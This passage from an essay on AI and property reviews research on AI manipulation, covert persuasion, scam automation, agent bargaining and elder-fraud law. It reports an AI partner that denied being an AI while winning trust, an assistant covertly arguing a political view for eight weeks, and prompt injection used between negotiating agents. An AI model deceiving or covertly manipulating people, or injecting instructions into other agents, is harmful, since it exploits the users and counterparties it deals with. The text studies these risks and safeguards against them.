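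Persuading people that a cause is right may do little to make them pay for it, which could explain why Gemini had a smaller effect on donations than Claude had in the Save the Children experiment. Claude argued for the donation itself. Gemini argued for or against a policy, and participants were asked for money only afterwards, on behalf of an unfamiliar group that the researchers had made up.

The finance results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from both British and American ones in how often they moved further towards the fund they already preferred, asked to see a financial adviser and staked the bonus. British and American participants differed significantly from each other only in how often they staked the bonus. Only Indian and American participants differed significantly in how often they switched funds.

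Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings about manipulation in one place may not hold in another. However, their comparison of countries combined people who talked to the AI with those who only read cards. Indian participants may have approached the investment task differently whatever the source of advice, so the comparison doesn't establish that the AI was more persuasive in one country than in another.

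The researchers also counted eight manipulative tactics in the public policy chats, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the AI's replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing minds on policy and at getting signatures and donations. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief than casting some group as the enemy or sowing doubt about sources such as the news media.

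These correlations are hard to interpret. An AI might turn to fear mainly when someone is already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is. Another AI system counted the tactics, and it agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult examples. The comparison between the two versions is more reliable, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. It suggests that an AI can drop most of its manipulative tactics and lose little of its influence. If so, rules aimed at pressure, such as the list of signs in *Odorizzi* or the European ban on manipulative techniques, could miss much of what makes an AI persuasive.

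Success in one area was also a poor guide to success in another, as the AI did best in finance and worst in health. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, by Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, reports a similar result. It ranked six AI models by how often they manipulated in six settings, and a model's rank in one setting barely predicted its rank in another. A regulator who found an AI harmless in conversations about vitamins could therefore infer little about how it would behave in a conversation about a house.

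### A week of friendship

The participants in these experiments were dealing with a stranger. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines relationships closer to Helen's. It studies romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend people online for weeks and then draw them into fake investments.

Twenty-two volunteers, mainly from a university community, spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each of two partners on WhatsApp for seven days. They believed both partners were people. One was a university employee with six hours' training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI built from two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It made small typing errors, took a few minutes to answer and denied being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded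 18%.

In a group of 22, those percentages mean that about ten people agreed to the AI's request and four to the human's. If three of the ten had said no, the gap would have halved. Each volunteer was paired with both the AI and the human, so the strength of the evidence also depends on how many people said yes to both. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would arise about 18% of the time, which is weak evidence that the AI was any more persuasive.

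The partners also recommended different apps. The humans recommended a puzzle and the AI recommended a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have preferred the tool. The human partners were doing this as part of their ordinary jobs, and a practised scammer might have done much better. Most importantly, installing an app cost the volunteers nothing.

The evidence on trust is somewhat firmer. Volunteers gave the AI clearly higher trust scores on standard questionnaires and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Some briefly suspected it, but it regained their trust, even after forgetting a volunteer's name.

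Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking victims. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% of the workers did nothing but find targets and win their trust, mostly by text and from scripts. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 on said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. They used it to translate messages, adjust the tone and draft replies.

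When it was time to take the money, a junior worker handed the victim over to a senior one. Insiders said this stage was too important to automate. The syndicates had a strong financial motive to find out what AI could do, so their caution is some evidence of its limits. But they were judging the models of 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since surpassed. They had also been slow to automate the friendly stages, because trafficked workers cost less than the AI.

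Interviewees also described how scammers move victims from small payments to large ones. The senior scammer shows the victim a modest profit on a fake investment site, often lets them withdraw some real money, and only then asks for larger sums. An experiment with a single request for at most £1 can't capture this process.

It would also be hard to spot from the messages. The researchers ran 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations through three commercial content filters, which correctly identified none of them. The messages were warm and supportive, while the filters were designed to detect abuse, threats or more obvious kinds of fraud.

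### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A digital mind might prefer to persuade an owner gradually, without ever starting an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a political version of this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an AI assistant that 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used for ordinary tasks. After four normal weeks, the assistant spent eight weeks arguing against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Other users had the ordinary assistant throughout, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

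The single open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points on a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by about 1 point, too little to distinguish from no effect. Covert persuasion did have a detectable effect on a broader measure based on three questions, but it was about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

The covert assistant had few chances to persuade users. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned. When it did come up, the assistant's instructions limited it to a sentence or two of argument. More exposure didn't seem to help, since the users whose conversations offered the most openings were no more persuaded than the rest. Users also partly noticed the attempt to persuade them. They rated the assistant as slightly more biased than others did and were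 less willing to keep using it.

These results are reassuring about slow, unnoticed persuasion, but less so about gifts, because an AI trying to obtain someone's house eventually has to ask for it. The open conversation is the better guide to how people would respond to that request. Money would also come up more naturally than basic income did, at least for someone like Helen, whose assistant pays her bills.

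Average effects also matter less here than in politics, because a party must persuade many voters to win an election, while someone who wants property can approach thousands of owners and take it from the few who agree. The scammers Gressel and colleagues interviewed worked this way, dropping anyone who seemed poor, sceptical or slow to reply. The average effect could be close to zero even if a few people would give away nearly everything.

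### From one pound to a fortune

In the Save the Children experiment, people were giving away a £1 bonus from the researchers, so someone who donated all of it was no poorer than before the study. The extra 21% they gave after ten minutes with an AI can't be assumed to apply to their savings. The recipient was also a well-known charity. People deciding whether to give away a house usually take longer, talk to their families and see a solicitor. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI may be more or less persuasive when the stakes are higher.

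Other differences make the experiments understate the risk. A real manipulator could spend years building trust, come back after a refusal and ask for the money in stages. Human scammers do all of this and sometimes take a victim's life savings. We can't tell from the experiments how much more often an AI would succeed.

King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writes that Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test manipulation when more is at stake. For property, a useful study would vary only the size of the stake. Researchers could pay participants £20, £200 or £2,000 at random and leave the money in their bank accounts for two months, until it felt like their own. Meanwhile, the participants would use an AI assistant for everyday tasks. They would know it was an AI and, like the voters in the basic income experiment, would have agreed in advance that it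 might try to persuade them.

The assistant would then ask for some of the money, on behalf of a charity in one group and to help with its own computing costs in another. Other participants would get the same requests from a trained human or a leaflet. Half of each group would talk to an independent adviser before deciding, and everyone would have a week to change their minds.

Participants would need to believe that their gifts were final, but the researchers would hold the money and return all of it at the end. An ethics board would have to approve this deception, as one did for the WhatsApp study. The researchers should exclude anyone who is in debt, recently bereaved or cognitively impaired, and an independent monitor should read the chats and have the power to stop them. The researchers would also have to plan for participants who had grown attached to the assistant, since one volunteer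 wrote after the WhatsApp study, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

The most useful result would be how the share people gave away changed as the stake rose. If they gave 20% of £20 but only 1% of £2,000, ordinary caution would seem to be protecting them. If the share barely fell, there would be more reason to worry about houses and pensions. The groups with an adviser would show whether independent advice, the protection English judges rely on most, still changes people's decisions after two months with a persuasive AI.

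## Project Deal and sales to better-informed buyers

A sale looks safer than a gift because the owner gets something in return. How safe it is depends on the price, which depends on how well each side bargains and how much each side knows. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a bargaining experiment using its own staff and their unwanted belongings.

### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which 69 employees in San Francisco, each with $100 to spend, traded through AI agents. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy and how their agent should behave. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without checking back with anyone. One bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agents made 186 deals worth just over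 $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

The agents traded in four versions of the market at once, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two versions, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Anthropic did not tell participants which version was real, or how the versions differed, until they had completed a survey.

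People completed about two more deals on average when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Anthropic compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two versions of the experiment. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller did, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences for goods with a median price of $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

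The instructions people gave their agents made less difference than which model the agents ran on. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews.

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

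Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this better than the rankings do. For the rankings to stand out clearly from chance, at least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest preference. There was also little to notice, because each agent made only two or three sales and about as many purchases. The price differences therefore come to roughly $14 a person, and second-hand goods such as a plush dog have no standard price to compare against.

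The experiment was small, the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic, which ran it, makes both models. The agents also chose whom to deal with, so Opus may have got better prices partly by finding better opportunities, as Anthropic acknowledges. But other research has found similar gaps between models from different makers. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), AI models ran an online business for a simulated year and haggled with suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the available bargaining range and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. The supplier's style of bargaining mattered much less than the choice of model.

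### Tobacco and the news from Ghent

Opus knew no more about the bike than Haiku did, and got more for it by bargaining better. A buyer who knows more than the seller has a different advantage, and American law has long allowed buyers to use it. The leading case is *Laidlaw v. Organ*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1817.

On the evening of Saturday 18 February 1815, Hector Organ was in New Orleans bargaining with Francis Girault, of the firm Peter Laidlaw & Co., to buy 111 large barrels of tobacco. That night three men brought news from the British fleet that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty at Ghent. One of them had a brother with a third share in the profits of Organ's purchase, and the brother told Organ early on Sunday. Organ called on Girault soon after sunrise, and Girault asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. According to the seller's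 lawyer, Organ kept silent, and they closed the deal at $7,544.69. At eight o'clock a handbill announced the peace, and the price of tobacco rose by 30% to 50%. Laidlaw's firm took the barrels back the next day, and Organ sued.

The trial judge told the jury to find for Organ. On appeal, Chief Justice Marshall held that a buyer need not share outside news that could affect the price. He thought the opposite rule would be hard to keep within limits "where the means of intelligence are equally accessible to both parties". But he added that neither side may say or do anything to mislead the other. The Court ordered a new trial because the jury should have decided whether Organ had misled Girault.

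Organ's lawyer, Francis Scott Key, had told the Court that his client's only trick was to get up earlier in the morning. He called equal knowledge a "romantic" ideal, since two people never know exactly the same facts or draw the same inferences from them.

A digital mind's main advantage would be its inferences. Suppose it values a farm from satellite images, soil surveys and shipping records that anyone can download. The farmer could read the same files but never reach the same conclusions. This meets Marshall's condition if "equally accessible" means that both sides may read the files, but not if it means that both could use them. Marshall didn't specify which he meant in his two-paragraph opinion.

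The official report of the case also prints an extract from the French jurist Pothier, who discusses Cicero's story of a merchant who brings corn to Rhodes during a shortage, knowing that many more ships are close behind. Pothier doubted that the merchant could in good conscience charge 100 for corn that would be worth 20 in two days, but accepted that no court would help the buyers. He also thought that courts should not intervene when a buyer keeps quiet about what he knows of the goods, partly because sellers ought to know their own goods best. That reason is much weaker when the buyer knows the farm better than the farmer does.

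Another reason for allowing silence, and the law's best one, is that a duty to speak would discourage research. Nobody would pay to survey a field for copper if they had to give the owner the results before making an offer. This is a weak defence of Organ, who heard his news from a business partner an hour or two before the whole city did. It is a better defence of a digital mind that works out something nobody else knew, which is the kind of buyer human owners have most reason to fear.

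### When a bad price undoes a sale

Courts sometimes undo a bargain as "unconscionable" because its terms are too harsh, even without proof of fraud, duress or incapacity. In *Ryan v. Weiner*, the Delaware judge Allen (1992) traced this principle to the eighteenth century and applied it to the sale of a small house in Wilmington.

Robert Ryan, a retired labourer with a ninth-grade education, was drinking heavily and had fallen more than $1,000 behind on his mortgage. His house was worth $19,800, and he had about $12,000 of equity in it. On a Sunday in May 1984, Norman Weiner, a property broker, arrived uninvited and offered to help him keep the house. At eight the next morning, Weiner drove him to a lawyer who was Weiner's friend and relative. In a ten-minute meeting, Ryan signed a deed giving Weiner the house for no cash, believing he was signing loan papers. For the next seven years he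 paid Weiner rent, which rose from $100 to $310 a month.

Allen cancelled the sale. He accepted the general rule that courts do not ask whether a price was fair, since value is subjective and judges would otherwise have to review every bargain. Courts usually make an exception only when the terms are shockingly one-sided and the party who gained from them acted oppressively. Weiner had rushed a poor and frightened man who didn't understand the papers. Allen thought that someone with far greater knowledge who seeks out powerless people has some responsibility to make sure they understand the deal.

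A court can set aside a sale because the price is absurd enough, even without bad conduct. The Arkansas courts set aside the sale of a $42,500 property for $1,900 solely because it shocked the trial judge's conscience. In a law review article, Russell documents recent uses of the doctrine against payday loans, mortgages and medical bills.

A legal challenge to the sale of an asset usually begins with a bad price. Courts generally judge a contract by the circumstances when the parties made it, and compare the price with the market value at that time. A seller who received the market price therefore has little ground for complaint, even if the buyer knew that price was too low.

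### Twenty plots at a fair price

Suppose Amir owns 20 plots of land. Each is worth between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and no public information distinguishes one plot from another. Given that information, the fair price for each plot is the average, 50, and Amir is willing to sell any plot at that price. His 20 plots together are worth 1,000 on average.

A digital mind that knows the true value of every plot buys only those worth more than 50. On average it buys ten, and because their values are spread evenly between 50 and 100, they average 75. It pays 500 for land worth 750. Amir is left with the 500 and ten plots that average 25, so his wealth has fallen from 1,000 to 750.

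Nobody lied to him, and he may not notice the loss, just as Haiku's users didn't notice theirs. Someone using the old public information would still value his remaining plots at 50 each, so his accounts would show 500 in cash and 500 in land, the same total he started with.

Unconscionability wouldn't help him, because he sold every plot at the market price. Even a judge who knew the true values would struggle to call any of the sales shocking. Allen mentions an old civil-law rule that protected sellers of land who received less than half its just value. No plot here is worth more than 100, so a price of 50 is always at least half its value.

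Amir could ask for more. If his price is *p*, the buyer takes a plot only when it is worth more than *p*, which has a probability of (100 − *p*)/100. The plots the buyer takes are worth, on average, (100 − *p*)/2 more than Amir receives for them. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of (100 − *p*)²/200 for each plot he offers. The table gives the averages for all 20 plots.

| Amir's price | Plots sold | Cash received | True value of plots sold | Amir's final wealth |
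|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 750 | 750 |
| 75 | 5 | 375 | 437.5 | 937.5 |
| 90 | 2 | 180 | 190 | 990 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

A higher price reduces Amir's loss but never produces a gain, because the buyer takes only plots worth more than Amir is asking. Amir avoids all loss only at a price of 100, where he sells nothing.

Amir's losses also compound if the sales repeat. Suppose the true values become public, he spreads his remaining 750 across new plots of the same kind, and the buyer again buys only the good ones for 50 each. He would have about 563 after the second round and, if the pattern continued, 237 after the fifth.

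### Ordinary commerce or taking?

People who do their research before they buy have always profited in this way, and markets need them because their purchases reveal information. Once Amir knows that the digital mind buys only undervalued land, he can infer from its offer of 50 that the plot is worth 75 on average, and he can raise his price or refuse to sell. If several informed buyers compete, he may not have to work this out. Two buyers who both know that a plot is worth 80 should bid each other up to nearly 80, which leaves him with almost all of the value. That protection depends on real competition, but copies of one digital mind with the same goals would have little reason to bid against each other.

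Amir can also stop the buyer from choosing among the plots by offering all 20 only as a bundle, for 1,000. The buyer accepts only when the total is worth more than 1,000, but good and bad plots largely cancel out, so Amir's expected loss falls from 250 to about 52. With 500 plots in the bundle, the expected loss would be about 1% of their value.

An index fund, which holds shares in many companies, works in much the same way. If someone sells a small slice of the whole fund each year to pay the bills, the buyer can't take only the best companies. But the fund can't protect a house or a family farm. It also has to buy shares, and if it must buy every newly listed company at the market price, better-informed owners could list their companies only when that price is too high.

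The case for calling Amir's loss a taking depends on the same side always knowing more. In an ordinary market, the advantage shifts between traders. Laidlaw's firm dealt in goods and might have heard the news first another time, so a merchant who lost one such bargain could hope to win the next. Amir has no such prospect, and he never agreed to a series of sales in which he could only lose, even though he agreed to each one.

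It seems fair to call each sale commerce and still treat the pattern of sales as a loss that the law should address. Many purchases of Native American land are easier to condemn because they also involved pressure on the sellers. Contract law is badly suited to addressing the loss because it judges one sale at a time. Rules based on the relationship between buyer and seller would help more. For example, company directors may not trade shares on confidential information, and a trustee who buys from a beneficiary risks losing the purchase even if the price was fair. If the digital mind also managed Amir's money, he could use its duty of loyalty to challenge the sales. A stranger who worked out the values from public records would owe him no such duty. A ban on selling would protect him from strangers too, but he could no longer raise money from his land.

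### An equally able agent for the owner

Another remedy is to give Amir an AI agent as capable as the buyer's. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The goods differed between the two groups, but the price difference fits the other evidence that buyers do better with a stronger agent.

Amir's buyer accepts his price and chooses which plots to buy, so better haggling would not protect him. His agent has to work out what the plots are worth. If it valued every plot correctly, he would lose nothing. If it caught four out of five undervalued plots before he sold them, he would lose 50 in the first round instead of 250. At that rate of 5% a round, he would still lose more than half his wealth in 14 rounds.

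An agent can be as intelligent as the buyer and still lack information. Anthropic found this in a second experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees at six offices gave away books and agents traded on their behalf. Each agent learned its user's tastes from a chat of about five minutes. Given a pair of books, the agent preferred the same one as its user 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their users.

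Two strong agents may also divide the gains unequally. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested models bargaining over supply contracts when each side had private information. Pairs of top models captured 98.9% of the possible joint profit, compared with 91.0% for the weakest class of models. How they split it still depended partly on which company made each model.

Some agents may be too considerate. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), reports that cooperative agents in the book market accepted titles their users had ranked lower so that everyone would take a book home. This is pleasant among colleagues, but it would lose the user money against a buyer who never makes concessions. According to the same report, Anthropic is considering how suspicious an agent should be of its opponent and how often it should check with its user.

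The other side can also attack the agent. 凤凰网 describes research by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. In one of them, an agent hid instructions in a message, a technique called prompt injection, to try to make its opponent reveal private information. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models as bargaining agents and measured how often they succeeded while staying faithful to their users. Prompt injection lowered that rate by 12 percentage points, refusing to budge by 9, and very low offers by 7. False urgency had no detectable effect, so these agents might have resisted the time pressure that helped get Odorizzi to sign. Most of the models were small, and stronger ones may be harder to attack.

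PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how Wall Street Journal staff used ordinary conversation to persuade an AI shopkeeper to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

Amir would also need a way to tell whether his agent was any good. Anthropic could measure what Haiku cost its users because it had run the same market four times, whereas an ordinary owner sees only one result. Consumer groups or regulators could run a similar test by having different agents sell identical goods and publishing the prices. The best agents may still cost more than Amir can afford, especially if the buyer can spend a thousand times as much on computing.

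A weaker agent could still usefully advise Amir to refuse when a better-informed stranger wants to pick out and buy single plots at the market price. Amir can follow that advice as long as the rent from his land covers his bills.

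## Elder financial exploitation and the attempt to stop payments

An agent can advise Amir not to sell, but can't stop him if he insists. A bank or broker often can, at least for a while, because most large sums pass through accounts that such firms operate. The United States, Britain and Singapore have given firms or the police new powers to interrupt payments. The British and Singaporean rules protect customers of any age, while the American ones deal mainly with elder financial exploitation, the illegal or improper use of an older person's money or property by strangers or by people they trust.

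### What older Americans lose

People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.75 billion to internet crime in 2025, 59% more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). They lost $3.5 billion of this to fake investments. The average loss was $38,500, and 12,444 people lost more than $100,000 each.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, collects complaints separately. Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, reports that people over 60 told the agency about $3 billion in losses for 2025, up from $600 million in 2020. The 6% of victims who lost at least $100,000 accounted for 70% of the total, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026).

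Many victims never complain to the authorities, so the FTC also estimates how much older people lose in total, including unreported losses. Its estimate for 2025 is $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) explains how the agency produced the previous year's estimate of $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. An earlier study had compared the victims in nine of the agency's fraud cases with its complaint records. About 2% of victims had complained in cases with an average loss below $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with a higher average. Dividing reported losses by these rates gives estimated losses of $50 per reported dollar at the lower rate and about $15 at the higher rate.

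The high estimate applies the 6.7% rate to every loss of $1,000 or more. The low estimate assumes that everyone who lost at least $10,000 complained. The table shows both estimates, reconstructed from the FTC's figures for 2024, in billions of dollars. The reported losses include some FBI complaints and a share of the complaints that gave no age.

| Size of each loss | Reported | Low estimate | High estimate |
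|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 0.03 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| $10,000 or more | 5.1 | 5.1 | 76 |
| Total | 5.3 | 10.1 | 81 |

The gap between the low and high estimates comes entirely from the bottom row of losses, where the evidence is weakest because none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more. The low estimate must be too low, since some people who lose their savings are too ashamed to tell anyone. The high estimate is probably too high, because someone who has lost $200,000 has more reason to complain than someone who has lost $1,500.

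Both agencies mainly hear about exploitation by strangers. AARP (2023), the American organisation for older people, tried to include theft by relatives, friends and carers. It estimated that victims lose $28.3 billion a year, $20.3 billion of it to people they know and $8 billion to strangers. The earlier estimates it lists range from $2.9 billion to $273.5 billion.

AARP's division of losses between people the victim knows and strangers also depends on how it adjusts for unreported cases. By its figures, 87.5% of people exploited by someone they know never report it, compared with a third of those exploited by strangers. At those rates, reported losses would be about $2.5 billion from known people and $5.3 billion from strangers, which fits the $7.8 billion that AARP says is reported to the authorities. The adjustment multiplies the first figure by eight and the second by one and a half.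 If 70% of people exploited by someone they know did not report it, instead of 87.5%, the estimated losses from the two groups would be about the same.

Bank reports suggest the opposite split. FinCEN's *Elder Financial Exploitation* analyses 155,415 reports that banks and other firms filed with the US Treasury between June 2022 and June 2023. Scams by strangers made up about 80% of them and theft by trusted people about 20%. Adult children were the culprits in nearly 40% of the theft cases. The reports involved about $27 billion, but this isn't comparable to AARP's similar total because it includes attempted payments and duplicates, and may count the same money both entering and leaving an account.

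The two sources can both be right, because a bank reports only what its staff or software notice. A wire transfer to a new account abroad looks odd, but a daughter who steals with her father's debit card can appear to be doing his shopping. Theft by a guardian, who has lawful control of the account, may be harder still to see. If AARP is roughly right about who takes the money, the systems built to catch scammers address the smaller part of the problem. A digital mind that had lived with an owner for years would be more like the daughter than the scammer, so a bank might not notice if it took the owner's money.

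### Who is susceptible

The FTC found that in 2024 older people reported losing money to fraud less often than younger adults did, and far more often reported a fraud they had spotted before losing any money. But those who did lose money lost more, perhaps partly because they have more to lose. The median loss was $900 for people over 60 and $1,650 for those over 80.

Cognitive decline raises the risk of exploitation, and may do so before anyone diagnoses it. In a study published in 2019, Patricia Boyle and colleagues at Rush University followed 935 older people without dementia for about six years. Those who were less aware of scams at the start were more likely to develop Alzheimer's dementia, even after the researchers adjusted for cognitive test scores. A doctor assessing such a person's capacity might therefore find nothing wrong.

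Isolation and low mood are also associated with fraud. In 2013 Peter Lichtenberg and colleagues reported on more than 4,000 older Americans in a national survey. Among those with the most symptoms of depression and the least satisfying social lives, 14% had experienced fraud in the previous five years, compared with about 4% of everyone else.

Banks and social workers can use loneliness as a warning sign when the danger comes from a stranger on the telephone. This sign would work badly if the danger came from an AI companion, because an older person might report feeling less lonely as she became more attached to it.

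### A small rate over a long life

Even the larger estimates are tiny next to what older Americans own. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, notes that baby boomers, now about 62 to 80 years old, hold 51% of the nation's wealth. The Federal Reserve's accounts put their share at roughly $85 trillion in mid-2025. AARP's $28.3 billion is about 0.03% of that, or $1 in every $3,000. (The true rate is a little lower, because the $85 trillion leaves out people over 80.)

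Annual losses compound, as Amir's did over repeated sales. The table shows what an owner would have left at several loss rates, as a share of what they would have had without the losses.

| Annual loss | Rate | Left after 20 years | Left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints, $7.7 billion | 0.009% | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| AARP estimate, $28.3 billion | 0.033% | 99.3% | 96.7% |
| Three times AARP's estimate | 0.1% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
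| FTC high estimate, $119.5 billion | 0.14% | 97.2% | 86.9% |
| Thirty times AARP's estimate | 1% | 81.8% | 36.6% |

Most of these rates make little difference to older people as a group over a normal retirement. They matter more if people live much longer, or if a family has to live off the same property for generations because nobody can earn a wage. After a century, an owner who loses 0.1% a year still has about 90% of the property, while one who loses 1% a year has about 37%.

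In the Save the Children experiment, Claude increased donations by about three times as much as professional canvassers did. If better persuasion multiplied AARP's estimate by the same factor, the rate would be 0.1%, which human owners could tolerate for a long time. Reaching 1% would take a thirtyfold increase over AARP's estimate, which the experiments neither demonstrate nor rule out.

An average also doesn't show how unevenly losses fall. An annual loss rate of 1% could mean every owner loses a little each year, or one in a hundred loses everything. In the second case, about 37% of owners would still have all their property after a century and the rest would have none. Today's losses look more like the second case, since most people lose nothing and a few are ruined. Insurance could spread the losses but would not reduce the total that humans lose to the takers.

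### How an American broker stops a payment

Suppose Ruth, who is 78, asks her broker to sell $200,000 of shares and send the money to a man she met online. What the broker can do depends largely on rules from FINRA, which oversees American brokers.

The first safeguard, which should already be in place, is a trusted contact, an adult the firm may call if it suspects exploitation. FINRA Rule 4512 requires the firm to make reasonable efforts to get a contact's name, but Ruth may refuse to give one. If she named her son, the firm can ask him whether she is well and whether he knows about the man, but being her contact gives him no power over her account.

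Next, the firm can hold the payment under Rule 2165, which covers customers aged 65 and over and younger adults whose impairments leave them unable to protect their own interests. The firm must reasonably believe that someone is exploiting the customer or trying to. The first hold can last up to fifteen business days (Rininger, 2023), and the firm must tell Ruth and her son about it within two business days. The firm can add ten more if its own review supports the suspicion, and a further thirty once it has reported the matter to a state agency or a court. The longest hold is therefore 55 business days, or about eleven weeks. The rule permits a hold but does not require one, so the firm can also do nothing.

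Staff at financial firms used to worry that a customer would sue them for disclosing her financial affairs. Congress passed the Senior Safe Act in 2018. It protects firms and their trained employees from liability when they report suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over to the authorities, provided they act in good faith and with reasonable care. The act neither requires them to report nor authorizes them to block a payment.

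Every state has an adult protective service, which investigates the abuse of older and dependent adults. Some states require bank employees to report suspected exploitation to this service, while others leave the choice to the bank. McGuire (2019) surveys these laws in *Whose Dime Is It Anyway?* and argues for a federal duty to report.

Financial firms often report suspected elder exploitation only to the Treasury, whose database is mainly a tool for investigating financial crime. My Compliance Resource summarises an analysis of these reports in which fewer than a third mentioned that the firm had also told a local, state or federal authority. The suspicious activity had lasted four months on average. A social worker who could have visited the older person in the first month may therefore never hear about the case.

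Training helps on a small scale. AARP estimates that employees who took its BankSafe course stopped more than $200 million in thefts between 2019 and 2023. Averaged over four years, that is about 0.2% of AARP's estimate of annual losses.

### What happened when states enlisted brokers

The best evidence on whether these powers work comes from *Deputizing financial institutions to fight elder abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2023), which studied a model law that state securities regulators drew up in 2016. The law let brokers and investment advisers call a trusted contact about warning signs and halt suspicious payments. Strict privacy laws had previously impeded such calls, according to Financial Planning's *Financial professionals have slowed the growth of elder fraud cases*. By 2020, 30 states had adopted the model law, according to Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*,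 and firms were neither rewarded for using the powers nor penalized for ignoring them.

Because states adopted the law in different years, the economists could compare the change in suspected abuse in counties where the law had taken effect with the change over the same months in counties where it had not. A national trend, such as a new type of scam, should affect both groups and so cancel out. The method fails if states tended to adopt the law just when abuse was about to fall for some other reason.

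Reports of abuse to the Treasury fell after adoption, and so did financial crimes against older people in the FBI's separate records. Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022), in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, found that the effect was stronger where older people were more isolated, and also stronger for high-value crimes. A draft of the paper puts the effect at 0.3 fewer cases per county per month by the second year and 0.6 fewer by the fourth.

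Rice Business describes this as a 15% cut in abuse, which may be a misreading. In the draft, 0.6 cases is 15% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the monthly figures vary. That makes the standard deviation about four cases, but it doesn't show what share of all cases disappeared. Other versions of the study do include percentage falls. *Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020) reports a fall of 4% to 6% in suspected cases and 4.5% in personal bankruptcies, and another draft by Carlin and colleagues reports a 6% to 9% fall in abuse. An effect between 4% and 9% seems the safest reading.

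Treasury reports are an awkward measure because the professionals whose powers had changed file some of them. A broker who settles a case with one call to the customer's son may not file a report, so reports could fall while attempts at exploitation stayed the same. New attention to the problem could also have increased reports and hidden part of the benefit. The FBI's records make the finding more credible because they come from a different source.

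The law also seems to have deterred exploiters. Bole, writing for Boston College, reports that advisers told clients' families about the new powers the law gave advisers. A nephew who learns that the broker may telephone his cousin has a reason not to take his aunt's money, but only if he expects the cousin to object. A digital mind trying to take the money could find out beforehand whether the cousin would object, and might spend a year winning her over.

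### Delays and refunds in Britain

British law concentrates on authorised push payment fraud, in which customers are tricked into sending the money themselves. Since 30 October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after the customer's instruction. It can use the time to question the customer or contact the police.

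If the payment goes through anyway, the bank usually has to refund the victim, up to £85,000 per claim, under rules that the Payment Systems Regulator introduced on 7 October 2024. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, but neither exception applies to a customer whose vulnerability left them less able to protect themselves. The rules cover only domestic transfers, so they exclude money sent directly out of Britain.

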